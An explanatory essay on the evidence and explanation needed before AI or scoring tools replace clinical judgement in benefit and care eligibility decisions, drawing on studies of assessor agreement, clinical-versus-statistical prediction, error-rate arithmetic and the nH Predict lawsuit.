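# What evidence and explanation should be required before AI replaces clinical judgement in eligibility decisions

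## What does it mean for AI to replace clinical judgement in an eligibility decision?

An eligibility decision determines whether a person qualifies for a benefit, service, treatment or legal permission, and often at what level. Many of these decisions depend on the person's health, so the bodies that make them rely on clinical judgement. Clinical judgement is the conclusion that a doctor, nurse or other health professional reaches about a person from examination, records and experience.

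Clinical judgement and the eligibility decision are separate acts, even when one professional performs both. A physician may conclude that a warehouse worker's spinal disease prevents him from standing for more than an hour, and the benefits agency then decides whether that limitation meets the legal definition of disability. A nurse who visits an older woman at home judges that she cannot bathe safely alone, and the eligibility decision is how much home care the state will fund. A hospital doctor thinks a stroke patient needs three more weeks of rehabilitation, and the insurer decides whether the policy covers them. In countries that permit assisted dying, a doctor judges whether the patient has the mental capacity to understand and weigh what she is asking for, and the eligibility decision is whether the law lets her go ahead. Some have proposed that AI could test this capacity.

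Software is used in eligibility decisions partly because the queues are long. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs two federal disability programmes, receives about 2.2 million claims a year. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), written by a group of American benefits and technology experts, puts the number of first claims awaiting a decision at 523,000 in 2017 and 1.216 million in July 2024. Over the same years, the wait for a first decision rose from 110 days to 231. One applicant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages. An agency in that position might buy a tool that searches the records or one that refuses the claim, and vendors sell both as AI.

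### Five degrees of delegation

What separates such tools is how much of the decision the agency hands over. There are five degrees.

1. The system gathers information. It finds, sorts or summarises evidence, and a person works out the result. The SSA's IMAGEN program, which searches an applicant's medical file and brings key evidence to the examiner's attention, belongs here.
2. The system suggests a result. The examiner sees "probably eligible" and must still reach a decision of her own.
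3. The system sets a default. Its result already stands on the form. The examiner can change it for any reason, but she has to act to do so.
4. The system decides subject to override. Its result takes effect unless someone displaces it, and that person can do so only on listed grounds, with special permission or after the event.
5. The system decides with no override. Nobody handling the case can change the result, and the applicant's only recourse is to appeal.

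The first three are decision support and the last two are substitution. The dividing test is what happens when the clinician disagrees and has no ground except her own judgement of the person in front of her. Under a default, that is enough. Under a restricted override it is not: unless her objection fits one of the listed grounds, the system's result stands and her signature merely records it. A signature looks the same on paper in both cases, which is why it proves so little. (If any reason will do, and she can act before the result takes effect, the arrangement is a default, whatever the manual calls it.)

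The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar line in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Human involvement counts as meaningful only if the person considers the relevant data, has the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and steps in before it applies. Only typing in the data or making occasional spot checks does not count. Under this test, an assessor who interviews an applicant for two hours, carefully enters the answers and signs a result she has no power to alter has only supplied data. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code should not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

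Defenders of automatic scoring could cite the same guidance, in which the ICO holds that a system that simply applies a rule set by a human may not be making a decision of its own. For example, a business that accepts only certain payment cards made that choice itself, and the card reader carries it out. Officials who wrote a care-needs score could say the same about a minimum age, but the argument is much weaker where the software weighs a person's answers about mobility, memory and daily living, since that is an evaluation of the person. In either case, officials who never met the applicant made the decision instead of the clinician who did.

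The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, gives a finer scale of ten levels, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advised designers to go no further than having the system suggest a preferred option. On the five-degree scale, that would rule out even a default. In aviation, unlike in benefits work, a wrong action may leave no time for an appeal, so the advice does not necessarily apply to eligibility decisions.

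The term "autonomous" can mislead in medicine, because it can include software that only makes recommendations. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's classification of AI for medical billing codes, revised in May 2026, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous category into three levels. At the lowest level, a clinician must still accept or reject each recommendation. At the next, the clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand. At the highest, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes.

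In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to all one-dimensional scales of automation. He traces the ten levels to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and argues that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when good design can provide plenty of both. He has a point, because a fully automatic search of medical records can leave the examiner's choice untouched. The five degrees avoid most of this difficulty because they rank only who can settle the result. However, they don't capture how software can influence a decision by selecting what the examiner sees. If an examiner is free to decide but reads only what the software has pulled out of 1,000 pages, one overlooked scan can cause a claim to fail.

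Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that the more autonomy a system has, the more scrutiny it should face. They study US unemployment insurance, where possible uses range from reading scanned forms to deciding claims with no human review. As an example of high autonomy, they cite Michigan, where an automated system falsely accused thousands of benefit recipients of fraud and some reported facing fines as high as $100,000. They think it would be a mistake to demand the same safeguards for the least autonomous uses. If claimants could opt out of a program that checks forms for blank entries, for example, the agency would have to run two parallel processes, and everyone would wait longer.

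That seems right, but their own ranking complicates it. They rank uses more by probable influence on the outcome than by formal powers, so they place a "preliminary decision", which a human adjudicator then reviews, immediately below full automation. An examiner with a backlog may have every right to disagree but seldom use it. The National Academy of Social Insurance worries that overworked staff will come to defer to a tool's output, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims more generally that case-by-case approval decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. The degree of delegation written into the rules is therefore a minimum.

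### Rules, predictors and language models

Three quite different kinds of software can sit at any of these degrees.

The oldest kind of tool is a fixed scoring rule. People choose the questions, points and cut-offs, and a computer adds up the score, so the same answers always give the same result. Australia's home-care tool works this way. The policy researcher Laura Davy writes in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that it sorts people into eight funding levels, that assessors may override the result only in pre-defined circumstances, and that the health department insists it is not AI.

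Developers train a machine-learned predictor on many past cases with known outcomes. The program adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. It then estimates the probability of an outcome for each new applicant. The SSA uses one such predictor, the Quick Disability Determination model, to identify claims that are very likely to succeed and process them faster.

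Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. They can read a medical file and produce a summary, a recommendation or a refusal letter. The SSA told the National Academy of Social Insurance that it was considering using generative AI to help write decisions.

People disagree about which of these count as AI. The AMA leaves the term undefined for billing purposes. *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes the AMA's classification scheme as technology-agnostic, because it covers expert systems, learned models and simpler algorithms, and categorizes them by their output. Eligibility decisions call for the same approach, because a man who loses care hours is harmed as much when the cause is a badly placed cut-off as when it is a neural network.

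All three kinds of system need evidence because each can be wrong in its own way. A scoring rule treats everyone consistently, but its points encode somebody's estimate of how much, say, memory loss adds to a person's need for help, and only a comparison with real people can test that estimate. If earlier examiners undervalued chronic pain, a predictor trained on their decisions will tend to as well. The Academy also warns that disabled people are often few in the datasets developers use, and that the records frequently fail to identify them as disabled. A language model can give different answers when the same facts are worded differently. It can also state something that appears nowhere in the file, and a tired reader may miss the error because the prose is fluent. An investigator who knows which kind of system is in use knows where to look for errors, but not how many there are.

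The Academy points out that a vendor's trade-secret claim can hide even a simple tool from the public as thoroughly as complexity hides a language model.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 700 of them in fact meet the criteria. A system decides every case, with these results.

| | System approves | System denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 665 | 35 (false denials) | 700 |
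| Not eligible | 30 (false approvals) | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

The system is right in 665 + 270 = 935 cases, an accuracy of 93.5%. Its denials are less accurate, since 35 of the 305 people refused the benefit were entitled to it. That means 11.5% of denials are wrong, or about one in nine.

Sensitivity is the share of eligible people the system approves, here 665 of 700, or 95%. Specificity is the share of ineligible people it denies, here 270 of 300, or 90%. These definitions treat "eligible" as the positive result, but some studies treat denial as the positive result, which swaps the two figures. The base rate is the share of applicants who are eligible, here 70%.

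The share of refusals that are wrong depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of applicants who are eligible. If the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a region where 900 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, it wrongly denies 45 people and rightly denies 90. A third of its refusals are wrong, even though its overall accuracy has risen to 94.5%. The FAA told designers of cockpit warnings that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive alarm will often be false. In this second region, the rare event is an ineligible applicant and the alarm is a refusal.

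Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, though they seldom do equal harm. A false denial can leave a disabled person without income or care, while a false approval usually costs public money. Because of this difference, the humanitarian aid model described in *AllotNet* (2026) may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The SSA's fast-track model similarly looks for probable approvals. However, speeding up only some cases can also be unfair. The cases the model picks are mostly cancers, and a contractor that examined it for bias found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among those cases, but could not determine whether the model was biased. In assisted dying, a false approval is the more serious error because it can end the life of someone who did not meet the criteria, so a system that could approve but never refuse would be dangerous.

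When the decision sets a level of funding, the table needs more rows and columns. Placing someone below the right level counts as a false denial, and placing them above it counts as a false approval.

In practice nobody hands the agency the labels on the left of the table. Researchers often measure something easier: whether two assessors of the same case reach the same result. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who approve most applicants will agree often by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Say each of two assessors approves 80% of cases, and they agree on 80%. If they were approving at random at those rates, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would deny 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone would yield 68% agreement. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

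(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In 100 cases, these two assessors both approve 70, both deny 10 and split on the other 20. Each denies 20 people, half of whom the other assessor would have approved. The 80% agreement rate obscures how often they disagree about denials.

Kappa also depends on the approval rate. If each assessor had approved only half the cases, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Two assessors who have learned the same mistaken rule can reach a kappa of 1, so high agreement doesn't show that their decisions are right.

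### Accuracy, proof and explanation

People who want AI to be "trustworthy" before it takes over eligibility decisions may mean that the system is accurate, that someone has shown it to be accurate, or that its decisions can be explained. A system can meet any one of these demands and fail the others.

An untested scoring tool may be excellent, but an agency that adopts it takes a risk, and so do its applicants. A neural network may do well in a careful trial on thousands of cases even though its developers cannot explain why it refused a particular man. A points score may fit on one page and be simple enough for any applicant to recompute, yet still give someone no points for the help she needs at night.

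The AMA makes the last two demands separately. It asks that autonomous software report the values it has derived, for transparency and explainability, and that the software's recommendations have demonstrated validity. For software that produces a score without drawing a conclusion, the AMA also suggests how developers might demonstrate validity. If clinicians already use a comparable measure, developers should show that the new score is equivalent to it. If the score is novel, they should show its effect on how clinicians manage patients.

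Evidence and explanation also serve different people. A legislator deciding whether to permit a system needs to know how often it errs, which he can't learn from an explanation of one refusal. The woman who was refused needs an explanation of her own case, because even if the system is proven to wrongly deny only 5% of eligible people, she can't tell from that whether she is one of them.

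## How accurate and consistent are human assessors?

Health professionals who assess the same disability claimant often reach different conclusions, and in US disability insurance the decision depends partly on which official handles the claim. Researchers know much more about this disagreement than about how accurate the assessments are, because agreement is easier to measure.

Disagreement between assessors sets a minimum for their error rate. If the criteria allow only one answer and two assessors give incompatible answers about the same person, at least one of them is wrong. Two assessors who disagree on 20 of 100 cases have therefore made at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, an average error rate of at least 10%. The rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong about some of the 80 cases on which they agree.

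### Agreement between medical experts

*Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 23 studies from 12 countries in which several health professionals judged the same people's capacity for work. Sixteen of the studies took place in insurance settings, where assessors must apply legal criteria as well as medical ones. The median reliability in those 16 was 0.45, on measures where 1 is perfect. Results ranged from 0.86 down to a kappa of −0.10, which is slightly worse than chance. Agreement was poor in six of the 16 studies and excellent in only two.

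In the other seven studies, the assessors worked in research settings and didn't have to apply legal criteria. Their median was 0.76. The comparison can't show whether legal criteria cause the disagreement, because research teams also tend to standardise their interviews and train their raters for longer. Across all 23 studies, assessors who used a standardised instrument agreed more than those who didn't.

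The evidence behind the 0.45 is thin. Some of the insurance studies used actors, invented cases or short written scenarios, and the median combines different statistics. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) counts only three studies with real patients among the 16 and describes most of them as methodologically weak. Barth and colleagues still thought ten of the 16 definitely or probably applied to real evaluations.

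Assessors can reach opposite conclusions about the same claimant. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 23 psychiatrists received the same history, medical reports and staged video interview of a fictional claimant with recurrent moderate depression. Eight found no impairment, four found no remaining capacity to work, and most of the rest made judgements between the two.

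These figures concern capacity for work. They don't transfer to assessments of mental capacity, which ask a different question.

### The Swiss attempt to raise agreement

If assessors disagree because nobody has taught them how to turn a diagnosis into a percentage of work capacity, structure and training should help. Kunz and her colleagues had reason to suspect this, because the top concern in surveys of people involved in Swiss disability evaluations was a missing link between the psychiatrist's findings and conclusions. The team therefore designed a rating form, descriptions of reference jobs and a semi-structured interview about the claimant's work. The form ends with a rating of the claimant's remaining capacity for suitable alternative work, from 0 to 100%, which the insurer uses to calculate benefits.

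Two studies, RELY 1 and RELY 2, tested the method. One psychiatrist interviewed a real claimant on video, and three others, chosen at random, watched the recording and read a summary of the medical file. All four then rated the claimant independently. The psychiatrists in RELY 1 attended three training sessions, but government reorganisation stalled the study, and on average more than a year passed before they applied what they had learned. For RELY 2, the team doubled the training hours and drilled the psychiatrists in the same rating rules.

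| | RELY 1 | RELY 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 19 | 35 |
| Claimants | 30 | 40 |
| Average gap between training and rating | 404 days | 41 days |
| Reliability (intraclass correlation) | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Standard error of measurement | 24.6 points | 19.4 points |
| Pairs of ratings within 25 points | 61.6% | 73.6% |

The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from differences between claimants:

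claimant variance / (claimant variance + psychiatrist variance + residual variance)

In RELY 1, differences between claimants accounted for about 43% of the variance in psychiatrists' ratings (457 / (457 + 88 + 515) ≈ 0.43). The psychiatrist variance (88) arises because some experts are stricter than others with all claimants. The residual variance (515), the largest of the three, covers the rest, including differences in how experts react to particular claimants.

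Better training made the psychiatrists' ratings more similar but didn't help them tell claimants apart. In RELY 2 they gave fewer extreme ratings, so the variance between claimants shrank along with the variance between experts, and the ratio of the two hardly changed. Disagreement remained large. With a standard error of 19.4 points, two psychiatrists' ratings of the same person would be within about 54 points of each other 95% of the time. In the team's survey of more than 600 psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and insurers, three quarters of the psychiatrists wanted a gap of no more than 25 points, and three quarters of the others wanted no more than 20.

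In RELY 1, five of the 30 claimants received ratings of both 0% and 100% for alternative work (none did in RELY 2). The psychiatrists nevertheless put their confidence in their own ratings at over 7 out of 10.

The comparison between the studies is weaker evidence than the randomised trial originally planned would have provided. RELY 2 also reused the 15 recordings from RELY 1 that scored best on the interview method, which may have made the training look more effective than it was. But the studies hardly tested the method fairly, because the psychiatrists often didn't follow it. von Allmen, Kedzia and colleagues (2020), in *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, analysed the RELY 1 interviews and found that experts barely explored the work-related topics they were supposed to cover, and that agreement was higher where they covered more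 of them.

In the 2026 analysis, Kunz and colleagues pooled 280 ratings of 55 claimants by 40 psychiatrists to find where the disagreement begins. The psychiatrists already disagreed about claimants' limitations before they turned them into a final percentage. Reliability was 0.46 for ratings of mental functions, such as attention and energy, and only 0.26 for ratings of what the claimant could do in alternative work, such as planning tasks or keeping going through the day.

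The psychiatrists also disagreed about how to convert limitations into remaining capacity for work. The rules stated that mild limitations don't reduce this capacity, yet among claimants whose limitations averaged "mild", the psychiatrists' estimates ranged from 5% to 100%. Critics pointed out that an average can hide one severe limitation when many others are absent. The researchers replied that such profiles are very rare, citing a co-author's ratings of more than 1,000 claimants.

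Kunz and colleagues mostly blame a lack of training and recommend more training, with monitoring. That may work, but they acknowledge the outcome is uncertain. An insurer choosing today between psychiatrists and software has to compare the software with psychiatrists as they perform now.

### Examiners and judges in the United States

In an experiment, several assessors can evaluate the same person. Benefits agencies normally pay for only one assessment per applicant, so researchers using their records have to compare assessors who handled different people. An examiner who approves half her cases may be generous or may receive sicker applicants.

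The way US disability offices assign claims largely prevents differences in case mix from distorting comparisons between examiners. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, interviewed managers at 12 large or otherwise informative offices and learned that a computer program assigned nearly every new claim to an examiner according to availability. Because assignment doesn't depend on how ill the applicant is, examiners in the same office receive roughly the same mix of cases over time, even in features that nobody records, such as how convincingly an applicant describes pain. If one examiner still approves many more claims than a colleague in that office, the difference must come mainly from the examiners.

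There were exceptions, as offices sometimes sent terminal illness claims to specialists, and some gave trainees claims involving particular kinds of impairment. But suspected terminal cases made up less than 1% of applications.

Maestas and colleagues applied this reasoning to about 2.2 million applications decided in 2005 and 2006 by some 8,700 examiners. For each applicant, they calculated how often the examiner approved other applicants, so that the applicant's own result couldn't distort the measure. These rates averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance explains little of this spread, since it would typically move the approval rate of an examiner with 250 cases only about three points from the average. Differences between states and offices explain some of it, because the assignment of cases to examiners is close to random only within an office.

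They estimated that for 23% of applicants, the first examiner assigned determined whether they received benefits, even after appeals and repeat applications over the next four to six years. Younger people, people with low past earnings and people with mental impairments were overrepresented in this group. The estimate spans the range from strict examiners to lenient ones, so two examiners picked at random would disagree about fewer people. For each person in the group, either the strict decision or the lenient one is wrong, but a study based on examiner assignment can't show which, so the 23% can't be read as an error rate.

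Later earnings give a hint. Two years after the decision, employment among recipients in this group would have been 28 points higher had they never received benefits. Employment above the earnings limit that disqualifies a claimant would have been only 19 points higher. Lenient examiners therefore approve some people who could have earned too much to qualify, while strict examiners refuse many who would not have reached the limit. (Someone who earns little may be able to work and simply not find a job, so even this doesn't settle who was disabled.)

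The examiners have no medical training, though they may consult a physician or psychologist about what an applicant can still do. The study therefore measures variation in the eligibility decision but can't isolate the part due to clinical judgement. Examiners have plenty of room for judgement, clinical or otherwise. Of the claims approved at the first decision, 42% matched a list of impairments severe enough to qualify automatically. The other 58% were approved because an examiner concluded that the applicant couldn't do any suitable job, given their remaining abilities, age, education and experience.

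Rejected applicants can eventually appeal to an administrative law judge, but judges' decisions vary too. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a commercial compilation of official data, puts individual approval rates between 8.6% and 98.2% for 1,000 judges in the year to July 2026, with an average of 57.6%. These raw rates exaggerate the judges' own influence, because some judges decided as few as 50 cases and different judges may have received different kinds of claimant.

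Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, used a statistical model in *Social Security Disability* (2017) to hold constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. A typical claim's chance of approval could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge, though this figure compares judges near the extremes. The model could adjust only for what the records contained, so it gives less protection than random assignment against hidden differences between caseloads.

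According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the spread among judges narrowed between 2007 and 2015, reportedly because of more quality checking and training. Claimants with a representative, such as a lawyer or a relative, won at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives may choose stronger cases, but judges may also respond to how well someone presents a claim. The SSA Office of the Inspector General audited the variation again in its 2025 report, *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates*.

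### British tribunals

In Britain, people who dispute a benefits decision can ask an independent tribunal to decide again. The official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June 2026 records about 20,000 social security appeals that tribunals decided at a hearing. They overturned the original decision in 60% of them. For Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, the share was 67%. For Disability Living Allowance it was 59%, for Employment and Support Allowance 46% and for Universal Credit 45%. (Universal Credit appeals can concern matters other than health.)

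These figures show that when disabled claimants take a disputed decision to a hearing, the tribunal usually disagrees with the original decision. They don't show that officials get 67% of all decisions wrong, because people who accept a refusal or give up along the way never reach a hearing. Claimants may also bring new evidence, so the first assessor may have judged the original file correctly. Tribunal members are human assessors too, and another panel might disagree with them.

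The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tracks first decisions through reconsideration and appeal, according to its *Personal Independence Payment statistics to April 2026* (2026). This tracking can show what share of all decisions a tribunal later changes, but not what share were wrong. Correction is also slow. Social security cases that tribunals closed between April and June 2026 were 37 weeks old on average.

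### Clinicians against formulas

The studies discussed so far compare humans with one another. Psychologists have also compared clinicians with formulas for 70 years, and those studies do measure accuracy.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and practising therapist, started the argument with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He gathered about 20 studies in which a clinician and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcome, such as success in training, recovery from psychosis or parole violation. The clinician combined the information in his head, while the rule used a table or a weighted sum fixed in advance. The rule did at least as well as the clinician in every study, with at most one exception.

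*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two methods across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, while clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Clinicians' experience didn't close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives them an advantage.

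*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies covering 56 years, all of them on mental health practitioners. In the most rigorous group of comparisons, statistical methods were more accurate than clinicians by a modest 13%, and clinicians were more accurate about one time in ten.

Part of the explanation is that a formula is more consistent than a person. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formula usually predicted the real diagnosis slightly better than the clinician it was fitted to. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it weighed the test scores the same way for every patient.

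### Does the result carry over to eligibility decisions?

There are several reasons to be careful about citing these studies as proof that software will be more accurate than the assessors it would replace.

In many of the comparisons, the formula used information that a clinician had collected, such as a rating of how withdrawn a patient seemed. These studies support using a formula instead of a clinician for the final step of combining the evidence, but they give no reason to think the examination is unnecessary.

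Using the RELY data, Kunz and colleagues fitted a line relating the psychiatrists' ratings of functional limitation to their final estimates of work capacity. The line starts at about 86% and subtracts about 27 points for each point of average limitation. The ratings have a standard error of 0.49, so if the Swiss insurer used this line in place of the psychiatrists' final estimates, the results would have a standard error of about 27 × 0.49 ≈ 13 points, compared with 21 for the psychiatrists' own estimates. However, their reliability would be only 0.26, compared with 0.45 for the psychiatrists' estimates, because a straight-line formula has the same reliability as the score it starts from. The insurer would get closer agreement mainly by pushing everyone towards the middle, and it would be worse at telling a severely disabled claimant from a mildly disabled one. A different formula could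 do better, but no formula can recover information the assessor didn't record.

Those studies also predicted outcomes that researchers could later check, such as whether a parolee reoffended or a student passed. Only some eligibility criteria can be checked this way. US law requires an impairment that will probably last at least 12 months or end in death, and that forecast can be checked later. The law also requires that the person be unable to do substantial paid work, but if they never try, no later event will show whether they could have. Nor will any event show whether a man "needed" 14 hours of home care a week instead of 10. When there is no outcome to check, developers tend to train the system on past decisions, so it learns to predict what assessors would have decided. Its score then measures how closely it matches the assessors, and can't show whether it is more accurate than they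 are.

The record also comes from formulas that had been checked against outcomes, so an agency can't cite it as evidence for a points system it hasn't tested. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even crude formulas with equal weights often beat expert judges, but those formulas used variables already known to bear on the outcome, and Dawes could test them because the outcome was available.

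Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the injury is decisive but too rare for anyone to have included it in the equation. Applicants for care also have rare but decisive circumstances. For example, a man with early dementia may score well on daily living because his wife prompts him through every task, but she has just gone into hospital.

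If ten applicants in 1,000 have a decisive fact that the software can't take in, it can decide all ten cases wrongly and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Average accuracy therefore hides these errors. A human assessor who speaks to the applicants has at least a chance of noticing the missing fact.

Meehl did not think the broken-leg case justified clinical judgement in general. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, points out that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to see too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. The broken-leg case is therefore a good reason to let an assessor raise unusual facts, but it gives little support for letting her replace the result whenever it feels wrong.

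### Inconsistency and bias

Assessors can err by scattering around the right answer or by leaning to one side of it. Statisticians call the lean bias, and for repeated judgements of the same case they relate the two in a simple formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's true capacity for work is 40%, and anyone at or below 50% qualifies for a benefit. Four assessors put her at 15%, 30%, 45% and 70%. Their average is exactly right, so their bias is zero and their average squared error equals their variance, 412.5. A tool puts everyone in her position at 55%. Its variance is zero and its bias is 15 points, so its average squared error is 225, little more than half that of the assessors. Yet if 100 such women apply and each sees one of the four assessors at random, the assessors will wrongly deny about 25 of them, while the tool would wrongly deny all 100.

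If the tool had been wrong by 15 points in the other direction, it would have approved all of them. A small consistent bias can therefore do more harm than large random errors if it moves people across the cut-off.

A uniform system removes the variation that arises when different people weigh the same recorded facts. Some variation will remain in the inputs, depending on who enters the facts, as it would in the Swiss ratings. A language model that answers differently when the wording changes isn't uniform. Uniformity doesn't remove bias, including any that the system has learned from past decisions.

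Agreement studies can't detect a bias that all the assessors share, and the other studies don't show whether human assessors are too strict or too lenient overall. British tribunals mostly hear from people who think they got too little, so they rarely see false approvals. The American earnings data suggest that assessors wrongly approve some people and wrongly deny others.

Uniformity also changes what happens after a mistake. In the American data, 48% of applicants refused at the first decision eventually received benefits, through an appeal or a new application. Some of them probably won because a different person looked at the case. The same tool, given the same facts, would refuse them again. The tool's owner could correct a wrong cut-off for every future applicant in an afternoon, which nobody can do with 8,700 examiners, but only after someone has discovered the error.

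## How can anyone tell whether an eligibility decision was wrong?

To find out whether an eligibility decision was wrong, an auditor has to compare it with a better answer, but for most criteria nobody has an answer that is certainly right. She can look up an applicant's age or address, but not whether his back pain rules out every suitable job, or whether an injection is "reasonable and necessary", the test for payment under Medicare (the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people).

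Some of the uncertainty comes from legal terms like "necessary" and "substantial". In borderline cases, two competent people can agree on every fact and still reach different decisions. It may be fairer to accept either decision in these cases than to call one an error.

A decision can also be wrong even when it follows correctly from the file. Suppose a neurologist's letter about an applicant's seizures never reached the agency. The examiner who refused him applied the criteria correctly to the evidence she had, but he was still entitled to the benefit. An auditor would find the error by examining the applicant, but not by rereading the file.

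### Four reference standards

Researchers compare decisions with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. For eligibility decisions, this could be the agency's past decisions, the verdict of an expert panel, the results of appeals or what later happened to the person.

Past decisions are the easiest standard to obtain, because an agency may already have millions on file. A developer can score a new system by counting how often its results match them. But the files preserve the assessors' mistakes and the effects of the budgets they worked under. Suppose a county runs short of money one year and tells its assessors to award 10 hours of home care to people who would have received 14 the year before. The forms don't record that instruction. A system trained on that year's files will learn to treat 10 hours as what such people need, and will keep awarding 10 after the money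 comes back.

Judging systems by how often they agree with past decisions can even make a better system look worse. If past decisions to approve or refuse were right in 85% of cases, a perfect system would agree with them only 85% of the time. A system that reproduced most of the old mistakes might agree 90% of the time, and its vendor could present it as the more accurate of the two. Any system with 90% agreement could be right in as few as 75% of cases, if every departure from the past decisions was a mistake, or as many as 95%, if every departure corrected one.

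Developers also have to choose which decision in each past case the system should copy. Nearly half of the Americans who are at first refused disability benefits eventually receive them, so a system trained on first decisions would learn to refuse many people whom the agency later paid.

An expert panel comes closest to the question the law asks. Several professionals who know the legal criteria as well as the medicine read the same file, decide independently and then discuss the cases on which they differ. Using several people helps because one member's strictness and another's leniency partly cancel out. If a single assessor's ratings have reliability r, the average of k assessors has reliability

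kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

as long as their errors are independent. Taking the median of 0.45 that Barth and colleagues found in insurance settings as a rough guide, three assessors reach 0.71 and five reach 0.80. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the members share, however. Panels are also expensive, and a panel that reads files without examining anybody will miss whatever the files omit.

Appeals provide a second opinion with legal force, and the agency already has to pay for them. But, as with the British tribunals, applicants choose which decisions to appeal, and they don't appeal approvals.

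Later events can show whether a decision was right on a few criteria, such as how long an illness lasts. More often, the agency sees only what followed the decision it made. If it refuses home care to a widower and he is still living at home a year later, perhaps he didn't need the care, or perhaps his daughter gave up her job to provide it. A broken hip wouldn't prove the refusal wrong either, since people with carers also fall. To know how the refusal affected him, the agency would have to compare that year with the one he would have had if approved, which nobody can observe.

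Researchers can get around this problem for groups of people, but not for individuals. *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, cites an evaluation of a scheme that required advance approval for repeated, non-emergency ambulance journeys. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths did not rise, even though the scheme refused some patients. That is good evidence against widespread serious harm, but it doesn't show that the refused patients failed to meet Medicare's criteria. A patient who met them could still have stayed out of hospital if, for example, a neighbour drove him to dialysis.

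The panel is the best of the four ways to tell whether a decision followed the criteria, but outcomes better show how much harm a wrong decision caused.

### The "90% error rate"

The most widely quoted error rate for an insurance algorithm is based on appeals. It comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to traditional Medicare. The families of two dead members sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut short the care of patients recovering from a hospital stay.

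According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the nH Predict tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The article describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had fractured his leg and ankle and received about 19 days of paid rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

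The complaint's 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients challenge the same share of denials, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and, on average, 1.8 reversals, and the other 998 denials would not be reviewed.

If all 998 were correct, 1.8 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 0.18%. If all 998 were wrong, the total is 999.8, or 99.98%. For any share appealed a and share reversed r, the share of denials that are wrong lies between

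a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

and that assumes the appeals themselves always reach the right result. The complaint's own numbers therefore allow almost any error rate.

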